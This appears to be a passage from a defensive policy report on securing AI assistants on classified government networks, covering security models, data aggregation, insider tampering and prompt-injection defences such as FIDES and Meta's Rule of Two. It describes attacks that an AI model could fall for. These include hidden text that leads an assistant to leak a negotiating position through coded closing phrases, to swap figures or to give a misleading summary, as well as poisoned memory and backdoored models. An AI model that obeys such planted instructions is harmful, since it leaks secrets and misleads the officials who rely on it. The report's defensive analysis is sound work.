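A cross-domain transfer is a controlled movement of data between networks of different classification. Material going up, say from an unclassified network to a secret one, often passes through a data diode, a link with a transmitter at the lower end and only a receiver at the upper end, so nothing can travel back. Software checks that each file has a permitted type, scans it for malware and may rebuild it in a simpler format. For material going down, a filter searches for classification markings and sensitive terms, and an official usually has to approve the release.

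These checks work well against malware, which depends on the structure of a file. Hidden instructions are ordinary text in a valid file, so they can pass all of them. Converting a Word document to plain text removes the colour from white lettering, but the words still reach the model. Turning each page into an image and reading the text back would remove most invisible text, though it would misread some characters. Instructions in a visible paragraph deep in an annex would still reach the model.

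An analyst working on a treaty at the secret level needs to read the other side's draft alongside secret cables, so somebody transfers the draft to the classified network. Analysts need captured web pages there for the same reason. A planted claim in those pages, such as one about a Ukrainian village, is transferred with them and may then look more reliable because it arrived through an official gateway.

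Classified networks also have to import AI models. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a fast-tracked migration to other suppliers and early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Each new model is a very large file built by an outside company, and it could contain a backdoor.

A department could avoid this risk by refusing updates, but that would leave known flaws unpatched. Updating quickly can also cause failures. A series of system failures in late 2026 included an outage of an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications. KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outages largely on the rush to patch and upgrade systems.

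### Four goals without a return path

Isolation affects an attacker's four goals very differently.

| Goal | Needs a return path? | What remains possible on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Yes | Only what an approved document, an insider or an intruder carries out |
| Mislead officials | No | The whole attack |
| Cause an action | No | Any action that the network's own tools allow |
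| Obstruct work | No | The whole attack |

A false summary misleads an official just as much on a classified network as on an open one. An agent on a classified network can't email outsiders, but if it manages logistics, it could send spare parts to the wrong base or change a readiness record, and the attacker would benefit even if no information came back.

Attackers could still steal information from an isolated network, because some of what it produces is meant for outsiders. In the fishing negotiations described earlier, hidden text made the southern assistant choose polite closing phrases that revealed the lowest acceptable share of the catch. On a secret network, that reply would have to pass a release check before it was sent, but the check would find nothing to flag.

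Isolation also keeps attackers from seeing which attempts failed, so they can't learn from them. A foreign service can still practise on the commercial version of a model, but a version tuned for the military may respond differently. Attackers do get some feedback from the government's behaviour. For example, if a delegation stops objecting to a coastguard's right to board boats, the foreign ministry that planted hidden text may guess that it worked, though there could be many other reasons for the change.

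### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

Computer scientists worked out the difference between protecting secrets and protecting against bad inputs in the 1970s. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, published a formal model of secrecy. It gives every document *d* and every running program *p* a secrecy level *S*, from Unclassified up to Top Secret, and imposes two conditions:

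- *p* may read *d* only if *S*(*p*) ≥ *S*(*d*), so a program can't read above its level.
- *p* may write to *d* only if *S*(*p*) ≤ *S*(*d*), so a program can't write below its level.

The condition on writing exists because a program may be faulty or hostile. If a secret-level program tries to copy a cable into an unclassified file, the attempt will fail, whether a bug or malicious code caused it. A manipulated assistant's attempt would fail too.

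Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed both conditions in 1977 to protect integrity. In his strictest policy, every program and document has an integrity level *I*, which reflects how far it can be trusted:

- *p* may read *d* only if *I*(*d*) ≥ *I*(*p*), so a trusted program can't take in less trusted data.
- *p* may write to *d* only if *I*(*p*) ≥ *I*(*d*), so a less trusted program can't alter trusted data.

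Suppose the southern officer's assistant runs at the Secret level with the integrity level "official", and the northern draft is Unclassified with the lower integrity level "foreign". Bell–LaPadula allows the assistant to read the draft because Secret is above Unclassified, but Biba forbids it because "foreign" is below "official". The table applies both models to the officer's work.

| What the assistant tries to do | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
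|---|---|---|
| Read a secret southern cable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the unclassified northern draft | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Write a secret briefing for the minister | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an unclassified reply to the northern ministry | Forbidden | Allowed |

Classification markings follow the logic of Bell–LaPadula, so a network that relies on them alone has no basis for applying Biba.

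### What both models would cost an analyst

With both models in force, the officer's assistant could read the cables and write internal notes, but it could not summarise the draft, compare it with the cables or write the reply, which were the three jobs the officer wanted it to do.

The ministry could run two assistants instead. One would read foreign material and have no access to secrets, and the other would read only official documents. An analyst would then have to read the foreign text, decide what to accept and write it up as a trusted note for the second assistant. Checking 40 foreign items a day at five minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes. Few analysts would accept this for long, and those who did would probably start approving items unread.

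Cables are also difficult to label because they are official documents that often relay foreign officials' words. If the integrity label is based on who originally said the words, the assistant cannot use much of the cable archive. But a false claim can enter the archive with a high rating if the diplomat's signature is enough to raise the label.

Biba also described a milder policy, in which a program may read less trusted data but drops to that data's integrity level. After opening the northern draft, the assistant could still summarise it, but couldn't write to the cable archive or change an official record for the rest of the session. This protects the records while restricting the assistant much less, but the officer could still read a summary with the boarding clause missing.

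Strict integrity rules are least limiting where all the material is official. MeriTalk reported that the Army's Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that helps recruiters with waivers and procedures, draws on a curated store of approved guidance. It could probably follow the Biba model and remain almost as useful. An assistant for diplomats or intelligence analysts would likely lose much more, because their work centers on foreign material.

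### Answers more sensitive than their sources

Under Bell–LaPadula, a document that draws on several sources normally takes the highest level among them:

*S*(answer) = max(*S*(*d*₁), …, *S*(*dₙ*))

Labelling an answer unclassified because all its sources are unclassified can be wrong, since the sources together may reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Security specialists call this problem aggregation. For example, an assistant could forecast readiness by combining separate maintenance, supply and deployment records.

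American classification rules have long let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive. Such combinations are hard to find in advance. A store of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, too many for anyone to review. An assistant's user may still find a revealing one by accident.

Aggregation also makes a narrow exit more valuable to an attacker. Getting 200 maintenance records past a release check would be hopeless. But if hidden text leads the assistant to work out from those records which brigade can't deploy, the attacker only needs to get the brigade's name out.

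The safest response is to treat every answer as classified at the network's highest level until an official downgrades it. That would stop some leaks but add to overclassification, which the Pentagon already considers a serious problem.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon wants AI to help with classification itself. In a memo dated 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed, within 180 days. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. These decisions determine whether information needs protection in the first place, and until now only specially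 designated officials have made them. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the rollout was under way.

The case for the pilot is strong because the current process works badly. An Air Force notice cited outdated programs, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper records. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes and that most of the information isn't especially sensitive. He also warned that AI could misclassify material faster, that an adversary might obtain it through allies with weaker security, and that more declassification would give adversaries more pieces to combine.

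A wrong label matters more on an isolated network than elsewhere, because labels help determine what may leave. If an AI system worked through the whole backlog and gave one page in 1,000 too low a classification, it would expose 140,000 pages. Human reviewers might make more mistakes, but theirs vary from person to person. A single model may make the same mistake on every page with a certain feature, and a foreign state that discovered the feature could search released records for it.

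An attacker might also try to cause such mistakes by planting text in the documents. No one has reported such an attack on ACME. The Pentagon didn't immediately tell Lawrence which models the pilot would use, so outsiders can't judge how well it would resist one.

### Need-to-know in a shared index

A clearance doesn't entitle an official to read everything at its level. The official also needs a job-related reason, called need-to-know. The Bell–LaPadula model represents this requirement by adding categories to each level. An officer with the label (Secret, {fisheries}) can't read a document labelled (Secret, {fisheries, naval}), because the officer lacks the naval category.

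Retrieval makes access restrictions harder to enforce. To search quickly, software copies passages from every document into an index beforehand, usually through an account that can open all of them. Each copy has to keep the access list of the original, and the software has to check the user against that list for every question. The check can fail if copying drops the list, or if someone restricts the original and the index keeps the old permissions. Often the list was too broad from the start, and nobody noticed because few people knew the file existed.

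These failures increase the amount of material a single hidden instruction can reach. If the index enforces permissions, the attacker can get at most what the affected user could open. If it doesn't, an instruction hidden in a letter that a junior consular officer asks the assistant to summarise could retrieve another office's naval plans.

Training models on classified data would remove the access lists altogether. The Decoder described Pentagon discussions about letting AI companies train military versions of their models on this data, which the models could previously only read. The training would take place in accredited data centres, after tests on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. But once a surveillance report has influenced a model's weights, permission checks no longer control which of the model's users can draw on that report. The department could limit who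 uses the model, but it couldn't easily limit which parts of the training data each user benefits from.

### An intruder already inside

Isolation offers little protection against someone who already has access. In 2016, the CIA lost a large collection of hacking tools from a system that, according to a former intelligence official, was kept in a separate building with strictly limited access. The Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda reported in *Разработавший хакерские инструменты Центр киберразведки ЦРУ допустил собственный взлом и утечки* that users of the system shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not compartmentalized, and removable storage was not effectively controlled.

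The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published some of the material the next year, because it had no adequate monitoring of users, according to Axios' *Security failures led to biggest information breach in CIA history in 2016*. It could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. An internal report admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. (A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former employee, in 2022.)

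No AI assistant was involved in that case. An intruder with similar access today could also alter an assistant, and would have several places to do it:

- **The document store.** An altered cable affects every official for whom the assistant retrieves it. Changing a single number may be enough.
- **The standing instructions.** One added sentence, for example about which sources to doubt, affects every user from the next question onwards.
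- **The memory.** A false note in one official's saved memory affects only that person, possibly for months, so an intruder can aim it precisely.
- **The chat histories.** Here the intruder only needs to read. A negotiator's questions reveal what the negotiator doesn't know and which concessions are under consideration, perhaps before any cable mentions them.

An intruder who changes a figure in a cable doesn't have to make the model follow hidden instructions, because the assistant will report the altered figure while working as designed. Low success rates in tests of indirect prompt injection are therefore no reassurance against this kind of attack. A department can restore altered files from a backup only if it knows that they were altered and roughly when, and the CIA in 2016 would have struggled to establish either.

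### The Mythos tests

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Later that month, an unnamed US official gave AP a more limited account of the same test. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

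The difference matters because a vulnerability is a flaw that might let someone in, and turning it into a working attack can take much longer or prove impossible. The official did not rule out that the testers exploited some flaws later, so the two accounts may be closer than they look. Warner spoke on the record but was relaying a conversation, while AP's source was anonymous but more precise. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Until one of them publishes details, the official's account is safer to rely on because the official claimed less.

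Warner's version spread widely after *The Economist* quoted it, and some social media users presented the quotation as a confirmed breach of the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, later said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

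The evidence for the model's general ability is better. The Next Web (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. But neither description of the classified test includes the testers' starting point. Such exercises often begin with a user account on the network. Success from there would not show that an outsider could cross the air gap, though it would be more relevant to an intruder already inside.

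In either version, Mythos was the testers' tool. Nobody has claimed that they used it to manipulate an assistant that officials relied on.

### The reported breaches of US agencies

In December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of breaking into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, a Chinese engineer released Artex that summer for defensive work, and it mostly tries known flaws that the target hasn't patched.

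In an AP report carried by KSL, a source said that the CIA breach affected an unclassified system for open-source intelligence and involved no classified information, and that the agency had resolved it. AP could not establish who was responsible or what information the intruders had obtained.

The link to China rests on statements from unnamed officials. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that intruders using Artex had in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the FBI did not publicly connect the tool to these breaches or attribute the breaches to China. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation. It was unclear how significant the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in the past.

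A separate case has firmer evidence of long-term access to government networks. An FBI agent swore in an affidavit supporting the seizure of three internet domains that hackers linked to a Chinese company had been active from 2018 through 2026, according to CTV News' *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*. The affidavit lists three Department of Energy national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health among the victims. It describes the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Senate only as targets, according to CBS 58's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more*, so the hackers may not have breached them.

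None of these reports mentions manipulation of an AI assistant. The CIA breach is still relevant to assistants on classified networks, because open-source intelligence is the kind of material analysts copy onto them. An intruder who could edit an unclassified collection of web captures could change what a classified assistant reads without accessing the classified network. AP's source did not say whether the intruders had changed anything in the CIA's system.

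## Designs that limit what a manipulated assistant can do

A ministry that expects some hidden instructions to succeed can still limit the harm they do. The model may follow an attacker's text at any time, so the limits have to come from the software around it and from what the ministry lets it access.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, usefully defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. An assistant that only displays summaries can at most mislead its reader, but one that can also open cables and send email could email a cable to a foreign ministry.

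Designers can prevent an assistant from leaking secrets by denying it access either to the secrets or to any channel for sending them out. They can prevent an unwanted action by withholding the tool it requires or by requiring a check before the tool is used. Limits on data and tools cannot fully prevent misleading answers.

### The combination rule

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three features that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Designers can easily overlook the third, because loading an image or showing the user a link may be enough to send data out. Users can also combine all three by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can then fix the problem. This is a particular risk for a department that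 encourages employees to build their own agents.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to harmful actions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

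If a task needs all three and can't be split into sessions with separate contexts, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the department needs another reliable way to check them. The table applies the rule to a ministry.

| Permitted pair | Example | What the agent must do without |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Comparing a foreign draft with internal cables for an officer to read | Sending or changing anything without approval |
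| A and C | Researching on the open web and filling in forms there | Cables, mailboxes and internal records |
| B and C | Updating personnel records | Emails and files written by outsiders |

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled all three pairs "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to secrets. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". How well the rule protects a ministry therefore depends heavily on which systems the ministry lists as sensitive. An embassy's social media account contains no secrets, but a manipulated agent could use it to announce a false evacuation.

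Meta also allows some one-way switches within a session. For example, an agent could do its web research first, then lose its external connection before it opens internal files. The connection has to stay off for the rest of the session because the web text is still in the context.

### Least privilege for agents

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. An official's AI assistant can often open everything the official can, which is far more than most tasks need. OpenAI recommends issuing short-lived credentials for each task instead. An agent asked to summarise a draft treaty would get permission to read that file for an hour, but no access to the official's mailbox.

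Limits on individual tools aren't enough. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to enter into a contract. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to email foreign ministries to arrange meetings should not be able to accept a proposed agenda.

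Some evidence suggests that removing tools helps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts work. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks are unsurprising, because a task that requires sending email leaves the email tool available to the attacker too.

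### Information-flow control step by step

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity, and ordinary software enforces where the labelled data may go. It uses the same ideas as Bell–LaPadula and Biba but can label individual values, such as the subject line of one email. An assistant can therefore handle a foreign text without losing all its other permissions.

Two designs from 2025 apply this to agents. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL, which Willison welcomed after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress". Costa and colleagues at Microsoft developed FIDES. Both designs build on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between a planner model that chooses the tools and a reader model that processes untrusted text but has no tools.

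Suppose an officer asks an assistant to check the latest emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. FIDES could handle this as follows:

1. The planner receives the officer's request and decides to fetch the emails. Nothing in its context comes from an outsider.
2. The software fetches the emails and labels their text untrusted. It stores the text under a variable name, and the planner sees only the name.
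3. The planner asks the reader whether any email requests a meeting. The software restricts the reader's answer to yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the reader to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. It passes the result to the calendar tool without seeing it.
5. Before the calendar tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against the department's policy, and blocks the call if they don't match.

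An emailed instruction to forward the officer's mailbox reaches only the reader, which has no email tool. The attacker can still make the reader give the wrong answer, creating a false meeting or suppressing a real one. But a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, and a choice from a list of eight carries three. Free text has no such limit, so FIDES can apply stricter rules to it.

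CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. Other software runs the program and checks each tool call against rules about where the data came from. FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can more easily adjust the plan after a yes-or-no answer from the reader.

FIDES can apply two main policies to a tool call. The integrity policy permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The confidentiality policy permits data to leave only if every recipient is entitled to read it. When the model combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, only people entitled to read both may read the result:

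readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In the fishing negotiations, the officer, the minister and the northern ministry may all read the northern draft, but only the officer and the minister may read the southern cable. Anything the model writes with both in its context may therefore go only to the officer and the minister. The software would block it from going to the northern ministry, even if the secret were encoded in a polite closing phrase where no content filter could detect it. It would also block a harmless "thank you for your letter" from the same session, because it checks only where the text came from.

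### Test results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after the team's manual review, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. "Slack" is a simulated workplace chat.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy enforced | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
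| Ordinary agent, policy enforced | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Planner that never reads untrusted text, policy enforced | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| FIDES, no policy enforced | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcing the policy stopped every attack, even with the ordinary agent. FIDES gets more work done under the same policy. Averaged over the four environments, it completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the policy and 84% without it. A planner that never read untrusted text completed 46%, though some of its successes were guesses or tasks where doing nothing counted as success.

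A fall from 84% to 50% is hard to accept as the "modest" loss of usefulness that Costa and colleagues describe. Their results with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, fit that description better. With o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent when the policy was enforced, and did only 6.3% worse when no policy was enforced. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer planning mistakes.

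Better models won't recover all the lost tasks, because many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to block that because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the policy enforced, and the count fell to zero only after the team inspected and reclassified them. Across all the designs, the reclassified cases included attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. Not counting such attacks may be reasonable for an agent that books flights, but in a ministry, altering a text could be all the attacker wants to do.

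The tests used one standard attack and did not adapt it to FIDES. This matters less than it would for a filter, because cleverer wording doesn't change what the code permits. An attacker would do better to look for data with the wrong label or a policy that allows too much.

### What the guarantee leaves out

FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data but does not stop an observer from inferring some secrets from the agent's behaviour. For example, an assistant might search the web for alternative fishing grounds only if a secret cable gives a fallback position below 50%. Anyone who can see the search learns something about the figure, even though no text from the cable has left the ministry. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially mean banning outward calls once an agent has read a secret.

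They also assume that the models, standing instructions and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a compromised supplier is outside their threat model. In the most successful version of Hu and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the trigger was a file path in the user's own request. FIDES would label that request trusted, so its integrity policy would allow the resulting command. Its confidentiality policy could still stop the command from sending protected data.

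The guarantee depends on correct labels, and cables that relay foreign officials' words are hard to label for trustworthiness. A department might also be tempted to mark a document as trusted because a filter found nothing wrong with it, in which case the guarantee would be only as reliable as the filter.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python. Even in the restricted version, a value's type can change while a program runs, and an error can redirect the program to different instructions. This makes it difficult to prove in advance where data can go. With a language designed for the purpose, the system could reject an unsafe plan before running it, though fewer developers would know how to use the language.

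### Successors in 2026

Some newer designs replace fixed policies with judgements about meaning, which makes them more flexible but gives up the guarantee. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a separate checker that audits each tool call without ever seeing the raw text from outside. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to forward an email, the checker returns an explanation of the problem and the agent gets one chance to correct the call.

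AgentVisor reduced attack success to 0.65% and lowered task completion by only 1.45%, a far smaller loss than FIDES had with GPT-4o. But Ying and colleagues tested it only against handwritten attacks. In their tests of indirect injection, six of the seven types of attack succeeded less than 4% of the time even with no defence, which made much of the benchmark easy. AgentVisor also doesn't check a corrected call again before it runs.

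*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced HARD, which uses a language model to rewrite an agent's defences after each round of failures. In tests against HARD, indirect injection succeeded 1.0% of the time and attacks through poisoned memory 6.7%. Existing handcrafted defences let through between 13% and 66% across four types of attack. HARD can respond to new attacks much faster than a team of engineers, but a department would have to approve a defence that keeps changing. A low success rate in tests also doesn't limit what the next attack can do.

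### Filters, training and instruction hierarchies

Most commercial assistants rely on making the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. Filters look for suspicious text before the model reads it. Adversarial training shows the model many attacks and rewards it for ignoring them. Instruction hierarchy training teaches the model to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then text in a document.

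These defences can all reduce the number of successful attacks, but none limits the damage from one that succeeds. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. They defeated it by presenting the attacker's demand as a necessary step towards what the user wanted.

Filters can also reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. In Ying and colleagues' tests, one filter stopped nearly all indirect attacks but cut task completion from 85% to 40% when there was no attack.

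Willison points out that suppliers often advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. This is a fair objection to relying on a filter alone. A filter is still useful as a warning of attempted attacks, but it should not determine what an agent is allowed to do.

### Approval steps

Human approval is the usual safeguard when a task needs all three of Meta's properties. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the system it would change and the destination. "Allow the assistant to use email?" is a poor question because it leaves out what the assistant would send and to whom.

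Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. By the time an officer refuses to send a message, the agent may already have read a sensitive file, and the information could leave by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

Frequent requests also tire reviewers, as Costa and colleagues note. Ordinary code should therefore handle every decision that a fixed rule can settle, and leave the officer the few that need judgement.

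### A safer way to handle the draft agreement

The southern officer in the fishing negotiations wanted a summary of the northern draft, a comparison with the cables and a reply. An assistant that does all three in one session has every property in Meta's rule. The ministry could divide the work like this:

1. **Convert the draft.** Software turns each page into an image and reads the visible text back from it. It compares the result with the text stored in the file and sends any invisible passages to security staff.
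2. **List the changes.** An ordinary comparison program, with no language model, marks every article that differs from the previous draft. No instruction in the text can persuade it to skip one.
3. **Fill in fixed fields.** A reader with no tools and no access to cables completes a form for each article. It can enter only numbers, dates and choices from a list, such as the subject and which side gains a right.
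4. **Compare with the cables.** A model in another session receives the forms and the cables but none of the draft's wording. It reports to the officer and cannot send anything.
5. **Write a linked summary.** The reader from step 3 summarises the draft for the officer and links each sentence to an article. Software lists every article that has no link. The summary never enters the session that contains the cables.
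6. **Draft the reply.** A model in a new session works only from points the officer has written. It sees neither the cables nor the northern text.
7. **Release the reply.** Software builds a clean file from the visible text of the reply. The officer checks the wording and the recipient, then sends it.

The table gives the effect on the main harms.

| Harm | With the new workflow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
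| The assistant sends a cable to the northern ministry | Prevented | The session with the cables cannot send anything |
| The reply reveals the 45% position in white text or a coded phrase | Prevented, unless the officer included the figure in the points for the reply | The model writing the reply has no cables |
| Hidden text makes the assistant swap the 45% and 60% positions | Very unlikely | No northern wording reaches the model that reads the cables |
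| The summary omits the coastguard's right to board boats | Easier to notice | The article appears in the list of changes or the list of unlinked articles |
| The summary gives a misleading account of that right | Remains | The reader can mislead using permitted words and correct links |
| An intruder alters a cable, or the model has a backdoor | Largely remains | The workflow trusts the cables and the models |

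### The misleading summary

An attacker who can influence the reader could have it describe the boarding clause as "cooperation on safety inspections", link to the correct article, and choose "safety" instead of "enforcement" as the subject on the form. The description is arguably true, and the link keeps the article off the unlinked list. None of this breaks a software rule, and an officer in a hurry might not open the article.

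The designers of these systems acknowledge the problem. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make FIDES's reader produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could stop the assistant from passing on anything derived from untrusted text, but the assistant could then no longer summarise outsiders' emails for anyone else. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the harms that the Rule of Two does not address.

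The ministry can make this attack harder. For articles about enforcement, money, territory or deadlines, the software could show the original wording beside the summary. It would have to find those articles by searching for words such as "board", "vessel" or "inspect", because a manipulated reader might put them in the wrong category. A model from another supplier could write a second summary, and the officer could look at the articles where the two summaries differ. The second summary would help less if the same attack worked on both models, as some attacks in Gray Swan's competition did.

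The list of changes helps little with a first draft because every article is new, so the officer and the lawyers would have to read more of the original, ideally before the ministry instructs its negotiators.

### The cost in speed and usefulness

The new workflow takes longer for both the software and the officer. Costa and colleagues say FIDES's calls to the reader add delay and computing costs, though they had not tried to make FIDES efficient. The officer's time is likely to matter more. If the draft has 50 articles and the summary links to 35, the officer must check the other 15, which takes 45 minutes at three minutes each. Reading all 140 pages at two minutes a page would take four hours and 40 minutes. The assistant still saves time, but much less than a one-minute summary seems to save.

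The officer also loses some of the assistant's most useful abilities. The assistant can no longer answer an open question such as "which of our red lines does this annex cross?", because the model that has access to the red lines can't read the annex. It can compare a percentage or a date, but a subtle legal condition may not fit any field on the form. The officer has to compare such conditions with the red lines, then decide which points belong in the reply.

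Strict controls can also make security worse if people avoid them. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push users towards less governed tools, such as the commercial chatbots some diplomats already use. Meta says its rule doesn't fit some agents well, including those that run in the background, where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

A ministry doesn't need the full workflow for every task. A tool that translates a published speech, with no access to files or email, can at worst give a bad translation. The strictest controls belong where an assistant would otherwise combine foreign text, secrets and a way to send information out. If a ministry can make only one change at first, drafting replies in a session with no access to cables is a good choice, because it removes the most dangerous leak in the fishing case and takes the officer only a few minutes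 to write down the points.

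## Official rules, testing and incident response

Little in current law would require a ministry to divide an assistant's work as in the fishing example. The binding American rules mostly cover government computer systems in general, and most official documents about AI agents are only advisory.

### Binding rules

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires US agencies to protect their systems according to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's main catalogue of security measures, Special Publication 800-53, covers matters such as access, audit logs and supply chains. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment the think tank sent to NIST in March, argues that the catalogue fits AI agents poorly. For example, the catalogue assumes that a department can trace each logged action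 to a specific actor, which is hard when agents create other agents.

FISMA exempts national security systems, including classified networks, from NIST's standards. The Committee on National Security Systems writes binding rules for them instead. But it draws its controls from NIST's catalogue, so a gap in the catalogue can also become a gap on classified networks.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems, with some exceptions. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025. Such bans are easy to apply to a named product but harder to apply to a model another company has built from DeepSeek's published weights. They also don't address poisoned training data in domestic models.

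The EU's AI Act is binding too, but it exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

### StateChat's authority to operate

A US agency can't put a system into service without an authority to operate, a formal decision that the security risk is acceptable. The agency first rates the harm that a failure could cause, then selects controls from the catalogue, installs and documents them. Assessors check whether the controls work, and a senior official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the official accepts it, staff monitor the system from then on.

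StateChat's approval took about a year of work with security and governance teams. It is rated FISMA High, which IBTimes UK describes as the government's highest security classification for such systems. The rating is for unclassified systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm, so it doesn't clear StateChat to handle secret cables.

In March 2026, the State Department switched StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’* reported that the new model's knowledge stopped at May 2024. The immediate deadline would have left little time to repeat a year of checks.

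A change like this can leave every control on the list intact, including accounts, encryption and audit logs, but the new model may follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. New models can also arrive through products that already have approval. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which the government's shared cloud review programme, FedRAMP, had already authorised. Weeks earlier, one of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack.

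Repeating the whole approval for every update would not work either. If approval took a year and the supplier released a model every four months, the department would be using a model about three releases old, possibly one with known flaws. FDD recommends testing at the first authorisation and again after significant changes to the model or its configuration. The table suggests how a department could match the approval work to the change.

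| Change | What it could affect | Response before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Every task, including resistance to hidden instructions | Repeat all the attack tests |
| New standing instructions or retrieval settings | Which sources the assistant finds and trusts | Repeat the tests for the affected tasks |
| New tool or wider permissions | What a manipulated assistant can do | Test every route to the tool and ask the senior official to accept the new risk |
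| New source of documents | Who can put text in the context | Test with that source's languages and file types |
| Security patch that leaves the model alone | Usually only the surrounding software | Run a short check and install it quickly |

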